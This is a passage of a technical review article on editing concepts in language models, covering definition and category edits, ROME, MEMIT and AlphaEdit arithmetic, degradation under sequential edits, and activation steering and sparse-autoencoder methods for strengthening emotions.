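# Editing Concepts Instead of Facts in Language Models, and What Follows from the Edit

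## What a concept edit is and how it differs from a fact edit

Model editing means changing a specific piece of a trained language model's knowledge or behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. Retraining a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to fix an outdated fact or unwanted behaviour after training. Most of their work changes single facts, such as who holds an office or which team a footballer plays for. A smaller body of work makes concept edits, which change something more general, such as what a word means, which category a thing belongs to, or whether an act counts as wrong. Concept edits look much like fact edits, and the same algorithm often carries out both, but the two kinds of edit differ in how much else should change as a result.

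### What there is to edit in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the end and repeating the process.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers adds to it one after another. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Some researchers interpret the feed-forward block as a memory in which one matrix detects patterns and a second adds the content that goes with each. After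 the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every question. Its activations are the vectors it computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

Weight editing changes the model's parameters, so the change holds in every later conversation. In-context editing leaves the parameters alone and states the change in the prompt, so the change lasts only as long as that statement stays there. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies editing methods by whether they modify or preserve the parameters. Steering, a third option that belongs mostly to a different line of research, adds a direction to the activations while the model runs.

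### Four kinds of edit in one notation

The usual way to write down a fact is as a triple of subject, relation and object. A fact edit swaps the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lionel Messi, whose team changes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

A definition edit keeps a concept's name and replaces its meaning. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, write a concept as C = (c, d), where c is the name and d the definition, and the edit as

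(c, d) → (c, d*)

One of their concepts is "publisher", defined as a "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". Victoria University Press is an instance, or example, of this concept. They make new definitions by borrowing from other concepts, so an editor could redefine "publisher" as "very tall building", which comes from "skyscraper".

A concept edit can also be written as a fact edit, with "publisher" as the subject and "has the definition" as the relation. Wang and colleagues do something close to this when they give existing fact editors the prompt "The definition of publisher is" and the new definition as the target. The two kinds of edit differ in what depends on the edited statement. A typical record in CounterFact, a standard fact-editing dataset, changes the twin city of Wellington from Sydney to Sheffield. In ConceptEdit, the benchmark that Wang and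 colleagues built, the record for "military person" includes twenty named instances, all of which the new definition should reclassify.

A category edit moves a subject from one category to another. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, write it as (s, c*), where s is the subject and c* is its new category. In triple form, the edit is (s, is a kind of, c) → (s, is a kind of, c*). If an edit turns a cobra into a dog, the cobra should bark and play fetch, and keep whatever cobras and dogs already had in common.

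Category edits and definition edits are easy to confuse because both change whether an instance belongs to a category. If a definition edit changes the meaning of "publisher" so that the word no longer applies to Victoria University Press, the press still prints books. A category edit that makes the press a skyscraper changes the properties of the press, which should now have floors and lifts, but leaves the meaning of "publisher" unchanged.

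A value edit changes a moral judgement or the behaviour that follows from it. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fits both kinds into the triple. For behaviour, s is a scenario and o is what the model does in it, so an edit might change (finding a wallet, action, keep it) to (finding a wallet, action, return it). For judgement, s is an action and o is the verdict on it, so an edit might change "wrong" to "acceptable". Each of these edits is about as narrow as a fact edit, but they belong with concept edits because people hope or fear that they will shift the model's judgement well beyond the edited case.

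### What should follow from the new definition

Put as questions to the model, a redefinition of "publisher" as "very tall building" should come out like this:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the definition of publisher? | a company that prints and distributes | very tall building |
| Does Victoria University Press belong to the category publisher? | yes | no |
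| Does the Empire State Building belong to the category publisher? | no | yes |
| Is a publisher a kind of company? | yes | no |
| Is a publisher a kind of building? | no | yes |
| Does Victoria University Press print books? | yes | yes |
| What is the definition of bacteria? | domain of micro-organisms | domain of micro-organisms |

*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests most of these rows. After the edit, the model should stop placing old instances in the category and start placing instances of the borrowed definition there. The superclass, the broader category that contains the concept, should also change. So should answers that depend on any of these. For example, a successfully edited model should no longer infer that a publisher has authors under contract.

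Niu and colleagues also check that unrelated instances stay unchanged. They choose instances that have nothing to do with either the old or the new definition, so their test doesn't cover cases like the row about printing books. Such cases seem more informative to me, because a clumsy edit is most likely to do damage close to its target.

Nobody has a rule for some consequences of a concept edit. Niu and colleagues ask what should happen to the definition of a car if someone redefines "wheel", since a wheel is part of a car, but they exclude such cases. They also exclude words with several meanings, because current editing methods replace the old meaning with the new one.

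### The standard measures

Yao and colleagues set out the three measures that most papers still use. Every edit has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers it should change. If f is the original model and f′ is the edited one, f′(x) should equal the new answer when x is in scope and f(x) otherwise.

- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the very prompt that the editor used. Here the prompt is "The definition of publisher is" and the answer is "very tall building".
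- **Generalization** is the same share over rephrasings. Wang and colleagues use twenty, among them "To put it simply, publisher refers to".
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers as the original did. "The definition of bacteria is" serves as one.

None of these measures covers the question about Victoria University Press, which neither rephrases the edited prompt nor is unrelated to it. A model could recite the new definition in twenty wordings, keep its answers about bacteria unchanged, score perfectly on all three measures and still classify Victoria University Press as a publisher. The measures miss the ripple effect, a change in another belief that should follow, or does follow, from an edit. Cohen and colleagues define it formally for fact edits as the set of triples that a model must add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit,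 and they call the size of that set the edit's severity. Some fact edits are severe. Moving Rome from Italy to France changes the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes little. The severity of a definition edit grows with the number of instances of the concept, and a common concept has many.

Reliability scores also need careful reading, because the usual scoring method is lenient. In this method, called teacher forcing, the scorer gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. To test "very tall building", it supplies "very tall" and checks whether "building" comes next, which is easy to guess regardless of what the model has learned about publishers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored the same fact edits in two ways, across six editing methods and three models.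 On its question-answering benchmark, average reliability fell from 95.6% under the usual scoring to 38.9% when the models had to write their own answers and stop by themselves. By September 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treated scoring on freely generated text as a core metric.

Definitions make the problem worse because they are longer than the names and places that fact edits insert. ConceptEdit's definitions average about 13 tokens and run to 45, and the model's own text can drift at each token. Wang and colleagues warn that even a perfect reliability score does not guarantee that the model will write the intended definition.

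Locality is defined by comparing the edited model with the original, but many evaluations compare the edited model with a stored correct answer instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, another standard fact-editing dataset. The model's answer agreed with the stored one only about 33% of the time. On the questions where it disagreed, 37.6% of the tokens still matched the stored answer under teacher forcing. Liu and colleagues propose measuring how far the output probabilities move between the original and edited models, which requires no stored answer. *HoReN* (2026), which deals with long sequences of edits, also compares the two models' outputs directly.

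### Why anyone wants concept edits

Redefining "publisher" to mean "skyscraper" has no practical use, but benchmark builders use such swaps because the old and new meanings are easy to tell apart. There are other, practical reasons to edit concepts.

One reason to edit concepts is that a single edit could do the work of many. Powell and colleagues cite critics who compare fact editing to "emptying the ocean with a spoon" because there are too many facts to fix one at a time. A person who learns a new definition of the camel family can re-sort llamas and alpacas at once, and Wang and colleagues hope for the same from a model. Their benchmark has 452 concepts with about 19 instances each (8,767 in total), and these are only a sample. But editing a definition saves work only if the ripple effects occur, since otherwise the edit updates just one sentence.

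Meanings also shift over time. Niu and colleagues give the example of "gender", which a model might define as a binary classification based on biological sex, while a newer definition treats it as a personal identity with a psychological side. After that edit, "non-binary" should become an instance of the concept, and "male" and "female" should remain instances. In the publisher example, by contrast, none of the old instances remain. The edits in both ConceptEdit and RelEdit replace a concept's definition with that of another concept, so results on them are indirect evidence about gradual changes like this one.

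The last motive is safety. If a developer wants a model to treat a class of chemicals as dangerous, the change has to apply even to chemicals in the class that nobody listed. Powell and colleagues argue that, for factuality and safety, an editor should produce consistent changes across a range of knowledge, as people do when they revise a belief. Huang and colleagues consider the main alternative, further training on human feedback, too costly and too coarse for adjusting particular behaviours.

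### Two senses of "concept editing"

Researchers use the phrase "concept editing" in two ways. Wang and colleagues and Niu and colleagues use it for changing what a concept means. In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it for controlling how strongly a model expresses a concept, "rather than updating knowledge". They test this with emotion. For example, they strengthen anger inside the model without changing its definition, let the model continue a sentence about a pleasant breakfast, and have GPT-4 rate the emotional intensity of the result from 1 to 10.

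The editing method doesn't show which sense of "concept edit" an author means. Han and colleagues compare four ways of adjusting a concept's strength. They class two of them, fine-tuning and rescaling individual neurons, as changes to the parameters, while the other two act on the activations. They also judge ROME and MEMIT, the best-known weight editors, insufficient for concept editing because, they argue, no list of separate facts fully captures a concept. Wang and colleagues, however, use those same two editors to rewrite definitions and call the result concept editing.

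Strengthening "publisher" in Han's sense would make a model write more about presses, authors and print runs, but the model would still treat Victoria University Press as a publisher. A high score on that task therefore doesn't show that a model reclassifies a concept's instances to match a new definition. A successful redefinition also doesn't show that the same method could make a model less angry.

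## Editing a concept by changing the weights

The best-known weight editor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change single facts. Two later editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, keep its basic idea but change the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues used fact editors of this kind to change definitions, so it matters what the arithmetic can do to a concept.

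### Which weights ROME changes

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. To find out which layers matter, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a thousand factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times each. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gave the correct answer. In the third, they kept the noise, restored a single internal vector to its value from the normal run, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

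The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The contribution of the feed-forward blocks peaked at 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed the subject's whole name.

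Later research cited by Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found that this tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Their paper, *The Anatomy of an Edit*, instead examines models after the edit. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, attention in the middle and late layers did most to raise the probability of the new answer, while attention and feed-forward blocks together lowered the probability of the old one. So although ROME and MEMIT rewrite feed-forward weights, much of an edit's effect passes through layers that neither changes.

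### One layer as a memory

The second matrix in a feed-forward block, W, turns the pattern activations produced by the first matrix into the vector that the block adds to the running sum. ROME treats W as a memory in which each association pairs a key k with a value v, so that Wk = v. To redefine "publisher", ROME finds the key for the name and a value that yields the new definition, then changes W so that it maps the key to the value.

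It gets the key k* by running the model on "publisher" preceded by each of 50 short random snippets of text, reading the activations at the last token of the word, and averaging them. The average is meant to represent the word regardless of what comes before it.

The value v* has no formula, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent while keeping the weights fixed. It looks for a vector that, when it replaces the block's output at that token, makes "very tall building" as likely as possible after "The definition of publisher is". A second term in the objective penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "publisher is a". Meng and colleagues added this term to preserve the subject's "essence", which makes sense when an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, because the Space Needle should remain a tower. But a definition edit should change what comes after "publisher is a", so the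 two terms conflict.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarizes which directions the model's keys usually take, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the name's target value minus its current value. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that Ŵk* equals v* exactly. Among matrices that satisfy this condition, Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the existing associations. The method is named for the added term, which is a column times a row and therefore a matrix of rank one.

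The same formula gives the effect on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × overlap, where overlap = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Every key receives the same push, v* − Wk*, in proportion to its overlap with the edited key.

### A worked example

Let W and C be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself before the edit. Let k* = (1, 0) be the key for "publisher" and v* = (0, 1) the value for the new definition. The push is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and Ŵ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

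The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. An unrelated key (0, 1), which might belong to "bacteria", has no overlap with k* and still returns (0, 1). Suppose Victoria University Press has the key (0.6, 0.8). It used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4), because its overlap with k* is 0.6 and it therefore receives 0.6 of the push. An instance's output changes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the edited one. I made up these two-entry keys to keep the sums easy, and real keys have thousands of entries.

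The arithmetic causes two other problems for definition edits. The new definition should bring the Empire State Building into the category, but its key presumably has more in common with "skyscraper" than with "publisher", so the edit barely affects it. When the edit does move an old instance, it moves it in the wrong direction. Victoria University Press should leave the category and go on printing books, but the edit pushes it towards "very tall building".

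The example omits questions that contain the edited word, such as whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. In these questions, the new value enters the computation at that word's token. Later layers could in principle combine it with what the model has stored about the press, although ROME's objective doesn't train them to do so.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME inserts one association at a time and requires it to hold exactly. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, inserts thousands together and asks only for the best overall fit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives: an equality constraint in ROME, a least-squares one in MEMIT. The MEMIT update is

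Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds all the new keys side by side, and R holds the differences between the values those keys should return and the values they return now. C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). It first computes a target vector for the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations for each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next. In a test with 10,000 facts, 96.7% of MEMIT's edits held on the edited prompt, compared with 21.0% for ROME, applied one fact after another.

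A batch that size could hold a separate edit for every instance in ConceptEdit. That would avoid the overlap problem, but it would replace the concept edit with a long list of fact edits and would not cover unlisted instances.

AlphaEdit adds a guarantee for existing knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P onto its null space, meaning the directions that these keys leave unused. (In practice some directions count as unused if the keys barely use them.) An update that passes through P has no effect on the protected keys, since ΔPK₀ = 0. The full update, where Kₚ holds the keys from earlier edits, is

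Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The table shows all three editors applied to the two-dimensional example. Here, MEMIT edits a single layer with C₀ set to the identity matrix, and AlphaEdit protects only the key of Victoria University Press.

| | Edited key (1, 0) | Instance (0.6, 0.8) | Unrelated key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
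| MEMIT | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
| AlphaEdit | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.29, 0.71) |

MEMIT makes only half the change because it gives the old association as much weight as the new one. AlphaEdit leaves the instance unchanged but disturbs the key it doesn't protect. If it also protected (0, 1), no unused direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. A real layer has far more unused directions, but their number is still limited.

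AlphaEdit's guarantee that nothing else changes is useful for fact edits, but in concept edits it can also block changes that should follow from the edit. The instances that ought to change category may be among the protected keys, and AlphaEdit has no way to distinguish those changes from unwanted side effects.

### Why concepts are harder than facts

Definitions are longer than the names and places that fact edits insert, and ROME has to find a single vector, at a single token, that makes the model generate the whole definition.

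Words with several meanings cause a problem in the key. ROME averages over random contexts, so it computes one key for both the financial and river senses of "bank". An edit to the financial sense will probably affect the river sense too.

The same dependence on the name can lead an edited model to give one answer to different questions about a concept. Yang, Pan and colleagues argue in *FiNE* that editors in the ROME family rely too heavily on the subject and neglect the relation. When a test keeps the subject but asks about a different relation, edited models often still give the edit's target. A model with a new definition of "publisher" might answer "very tall building" when someone asks what a publisher pays its authors.

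Abstract categories may also be harder to edit than specific things. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) defines "perplexingness" as how far a piece of knowledge departs from the patterns a model has learned. New statements about broad categories consistently scored higher on this measure than new statements about the specific things in those categories.

A concept also has many instances, each with its own name and therefore its own key. Editing them together would be easier if a model stored everything about a category in one place.

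### Where category knowledge sits

Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, looked for such a place in three sizes of GPT-2. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 120,000 short facts on 34 topics. Some topics formed taxonomies, running from the American crow and the domestic dog up through genus, family and order to all organisms with complex cells. Others covered wholes and their parts, using eleven organ systems of the human body and nine systems of a car.

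GPT-2 completed roughly one in five of the facts correctly, and Burger and colleagues then applied the causal tracing from the ROME paper to those facts. For each topic, they ranked the layers by importance. If the rankings for two topics correlate strongly, the model relies on its layers in a similar way for both.

In the largest model, the feed-forward rankings correlated at 0.82 on average among the bird topics and at 0.76 among the dog topics. Correlations were lower among the part-whole topics, at 0.66 for cars and 0.56 for organs. Across groups, birds and dogs correlated at 0.79, and birds and car systems at 0.62. Birds and dogs each correlated at only 0.11 with a baseline of miscellaneous facts, well below all of these figures, which suggests that related categories share a pattern.

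But no category had its own region of the model. The most important layer was layer 5 for the American crow, 4 for its genus, 16 for the crow family, 5 for the order of perching birds and 15 for birds as a class. A method for editing the concept "bird" would have no obvious layer to target, and any layer it changed would also matter for dogs.

Even the shared pattern may come partly from the data. In the smallest model, every pair of groups correlated at around 0.9, including birds and car systems, while all four groups correlated below 0.5 with the baseline. Birds and car systems have little in common except that a chatbot wrote all the sentences about them in the same format. The study also covers only GPT-2, because tracing anything larger would have taken over a month of computing.

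### Many edits in a row

Maintaining a model by editing it takes many edits, and each one changes weights that earlier edits have already changed. Early weight-editing methods worked badly under these conditions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports on using MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts into GPT-J, one at a time. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. It also forgot earlier edits, though with ROME it forgot almost three times as many.

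*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods of the time preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the damage to the condition number of the edited matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. This is roughly how much more the matrix stretches vectors in one direction than in another. When the condition number is high, a small change to the matrix can badly disrupt the match between keys and values. Sequential edits raise it because their updates partly point in the same direction and add up. The largest singular value of the summed updates was about 7 after 10 MEMIT edits and 935 after 200, so the 201st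 edit probably does much more harm than the first. The paper's remedy, PRUNE, shrinks any singular value of the summed updates that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix.

Ma and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison between concept edits and fact edits. They used ROME to apply up to 200 definition edits from ConceptEdit to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested the model on tasks including mathematical word problems. Reliability here is the share of all edits made that still held after the last one.

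| Concept edits | Word problems, ROME | Word problems, ROME with PRUNE | Reliability, ROME | Reliability, ROME with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 89% | 49% | 76% |
| 50 | 21% | 85% | 55% | 57% |
| 100 | 12% | 91% | 28% | 46% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 10% | 36% |

With fact edits, the same model's general abilities had stayed fairly stable up to about 50 edits and declined noticeably only beyond 100. Concept edits therefore did more damage, and after fewer edits. PRUNE preserved most of the model's ability to solve word problems, but about two thirds of the edits were still lost by the end. The model also mostly kept placing the old instances in the redefined category.

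Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is harder to edit because it is more abstract. They may be right, but their experiment can't separate abstractness from length. A long definition may need a larger change to the weights than a short name, and larger changes would raise the condition number faster whatever the text was about. Repeating the experiment with equally long facts would help to settle this. The result also comes from one editor and one model, and it isn't clear how far it applies to others. Ma and colleagues report that larger models degraded more after the same number of edits, whereas Li and colleagues found that larger models degraded less under ROME and that size made no difference under MEMIT. I find Li's comparison more convincing because it used six sizes of a single model family, while Ma's models differed in more than size.

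Editors have improved much since then, at least on facts. After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, 98.9% of the edits held with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the AlphaEdit figure but found that the score dropped to about 49% at 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. This measure counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so 49% is no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and Llama 3 to 69%, for reasons that remain unclear, while the other two models hadn't recovered at all. Llama 3's general knowledge and its ability to judge which requests to refuse also declined sharply.

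Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit failed almost completely on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. It probably failed on Gemma 2 because the model rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the running sum, which breaks the linear arithmetic behind the edit. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when the probability scores were still excellent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code caused this. The incoherence matters for editing definitions because a model has to be able to write a definition out, whereas good probability scores might be enough for a fact edit.

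Other work from 2026 addresses the growth of the weights directly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) shows that the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, explodes as MEMIT's edits start to fail. The paper proposes rescaling each new value vector to the original model's normal size while keeping its direction. This delayed the decline more than fourfold on average, and the editor made about 20,000 single edits without clear degradation. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several long-lasting editors share a normalization step and collapse immediately if it is removed. With this step, updates stay bounded and nearly at right angles to one another, and early edits can make later ones more stable.

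However, a long series of edits to unrelated facts may be easier than several edits to facts about the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studied the second case and tested whether models could still follow instructions that drew on the edits. Its own method scored 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to Llama 3.1 and 59.2% after 40. Editing a concept is more like this than like editing 20,000 unrelated facts, because the definition, superclass and properties of "publisher" are all facts about the same subject.

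### Editing fewer weights

Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the model. *HiEdit* (2026) trains a controller to pick different layers for each edit. In its Llama 3 examples, the model still reproduced both early and recent edits correctly after 20,000 edits, while models edited with competing methods often produced garbled text or lost the early edits.

Yang and colleagues' method, FiNE, edits the weights of individual neurons, where a neuron is one entry in the list of activations that W receives. FiNE scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how much its output weights promote the token in question, and picks the highest scorers across all layers. It then adjusts only those neurons' output weights. In their tests on facts, FiNE did better than ROME-style editors, especially on locality. FiNE selects neurons for the tokens of one particular answer, so there is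 no more reason than with ROME to expect an edit to reach the instances of a concept.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is sparser still, although it isn't strictly a weight editor. It trains its changes in a separate module, which imitates the feed-forward block using more interpretable features, and injects the difference into the model as it runs. Models edited with SCAN kept their scores on general benchmarks through 3,000 fact edits, while accuracy under MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000.

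When Liu and colleagues traced a prompt about a mathematician's mother tongue, they found two features that favoured language names in general, such as Spanish, Arabic and Korean. Changing these features would have affected many other facts about languages, so SCAN filters out such general features and keeps those that are active on the person's name. This is sensible for a fact edit, but someone who wanted to change the model's concept of a language might start with the features that SCAN discards.

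## Editing a concept by changing the activations

Weight editors such as ROME use a concept's name to edit it. Other methods look for the concept in the model's activations and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. These methods rely on the idea, set out in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), that language models represent many high-level concepts as directions in activation space. For example, if anger is a direction, moving an activation along it should make the output angrier.

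### Steering vectors

To find the direction for anger, a researcher collects sentences that express anger and sentences that don't, runs the model on both sets and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the mean difference between them:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_pos − h_neg)

While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to each activation:

h′ = h + kv

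The number k sets the strength, and a negative k weakens the concept. Suppose activations have only two entries, and that angry sentences average (3, 1) and neutral ones (1, 1). Their difference is v = (2, 0), so steering with k = 1 turns (0, 4) into (2, 4) and (5, 2) into (7, 2). Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text is about, whereas the change ROME makes depends on how much a key overlaps with the edited one.

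Other formulas use the same direction. *MidSteer* (2026) describes erasing a concept as a projection, which removes the part of an activation along the direction, and switching a concept as a reflection, which reverses that part. In the example, erasing anger turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), and switching it gives (−5, 2). *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) criticizes most steering methods for reducing a concept to a single direction, and instead represents each concept by a region with several dimensions.

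### Sparse autoencoders

Anyone who builds a steering vector has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) names this as a main difference between the two approaches. The autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer:

c = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

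h_rec = W₂c + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector c has many more entries than h, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. Each entry is the weight on one column of W₂, called a feature, in the reconstruction h_rec. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept.

To strengthen a concept, a researcher sets its feature's entry to a large constant C and leaves the other entries unchanged. This moves the reconstruction by (C − c_k) times the feature's column, where c_k is the entry's original value. The change is smaller when the feature is already active, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount every time. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the error h − h_rec before the edit and add it back afterward, so that only the chosen feature changes (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026).

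The researcher also has to find the right feature among tens of thousands. Han and colleagues gave the model prompts that the name of an emotion would complete, and scored each feature by its activation times its effect on the probability of that name. They then set each of the ten highest-scoring features to a very large value. When the anger feature is set this high, the model just repeats the word "anger". The feature they wanted was among the top ten for 79.8% of the sentences they sampled.

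### Neuron editing

Neuron editing rescales the activations of individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. To find the neurons responsible for anger, the method raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the word "anger". It repeats this for every neuron and keeps those with the highest totals. Han and colleagues kept 400 to 500 neurons for each emotion and multiplied their activations by a constant. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the same constant would have the same effect, so they class neuron editing as a change to the parameters.

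### Six emotions in two models

Han and colleagues compared these three methods with fine-tuning a single feed-forward matrix. They used six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They had 400 sentences for each emotion and used half of them for testing. GPT-4 judged the text from before and after each edit, in both orders because it tends to favour one position. People checked 800 of these judgements and agreed with about 92%.

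The table gives the average share of test sentences on which each method succeeded in strengthening the emotion.

| Model and layer | Autoencoder feature | Steering vector | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | – | 100% | 37.93% | 38.91% |
| Llama, layer 20 | 97.54% | 82.76% | 34.48% | 25.62% |
| Llama, layer 30 | 73.48% | 61.73% | 46.56% | 36.19% |
| Gemma, layer 5 | – | 100% | 45.81% | 33.50% |
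| Gemma, layer 15 | – | 98.52% | 45.32% | 26.11% |
| Gemma, layer 24 | 95.57% | 47.29% | 48.28% | 26.60% |

A dash marks a layer where Han and colleagues found no features for the emotions, except that they found one for sadness in each of Gemma's two earlier layers.

Han and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are the most reliable method. That is true on average in the three layers where they could test both methods, although steering did better on happiness in Llama's layer 30 (84% to 65%). But a researcher can usually choose the layer, and steering at its best layer beat the autoencoder at its best layer in both models. They say the features are missing because early layers deal with word fragments and simple words, and concepts form later. Yet steering worked on every test sentence at layer 5, so the model must have had some usable direction for emotion there, even if no single feature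 matched it.

Fine-tuning probably did badly for reasons specific to this test. It used only 1,200 sentences per emotion, and Han and colleagues suggest that the simplicity of their dataset may partly explain the result.

They also report that the edits hardly affected general abilities and sometimes slightly improved them. The improvement looks like the result of an error in the baseline. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the unedited Llama scored 60% and the four edited versions scored 75% to 79%. On the other four tests, every method lowered Llama's average, by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

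### Raising a word or raising a concept

An edit can make a model say "anger" more often without making it write angrily. Han and colleagues checked for this in their breakfast example, measuring the average probability of several groups of words over the next 20 tokens before and after they strengthened anger. Their figures work out to the following multiples of the original probabilities:

| Words | Neuron editing | Autoencoder feature | Steering vector |
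|---|---|---|---|
| "anger" | × 7 | × 1,100 | × 9 |
| Synonyms, such as "rage" and "fury" | × 1.8 | × 220 | × 9 |
| Related words, such as "argument" and "yelling" | × 1.0 | × 54 | × 20 |
| Antonyms, such as "joy" and "calmness" | × 0.3 | × 0.4 | × 0.1 |
| Unrelated words, such as "banana" | × 0.4 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |

Han and colleagues conclude that neuron editing captures a text pattern rather than a concept, because it raises the concept word without its synonyms. This slightly overstates the result, since the synonyms nearly doubled, but the contrast with the other two methods is large. The generated text shows the same contrast. The unedited model wrote that "you" feel good, happy and ready to start the day. Neuron editing removed the word "happy" but left the mood cheerful. With the autoencoder feature turned up, the person felt frustrated about not getting enough sleep.

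Neuron editing probably fails here because it selects neurons that raise the probability of one word, so amplifying them makes that word more likely. ROME has a similar weakness because its search optimizes for the words of the new definition. The autoencoder's very large effect on "anger" is also partly expected, since Han and colleagues chose the feature by checking that it made the model repeat that word. Its effect on the synonyms is better evidence that the feature represents anger. The effect on antonyms is less impressive than it looks because unrelated words fell just as much. Only steering clearly suppressed antonyms more than words like "banana". All of these figures come from one prompt.

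### A benchmark that ranks the methods differently

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested far more concepts and got nearly the opposite ranking. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each steered response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

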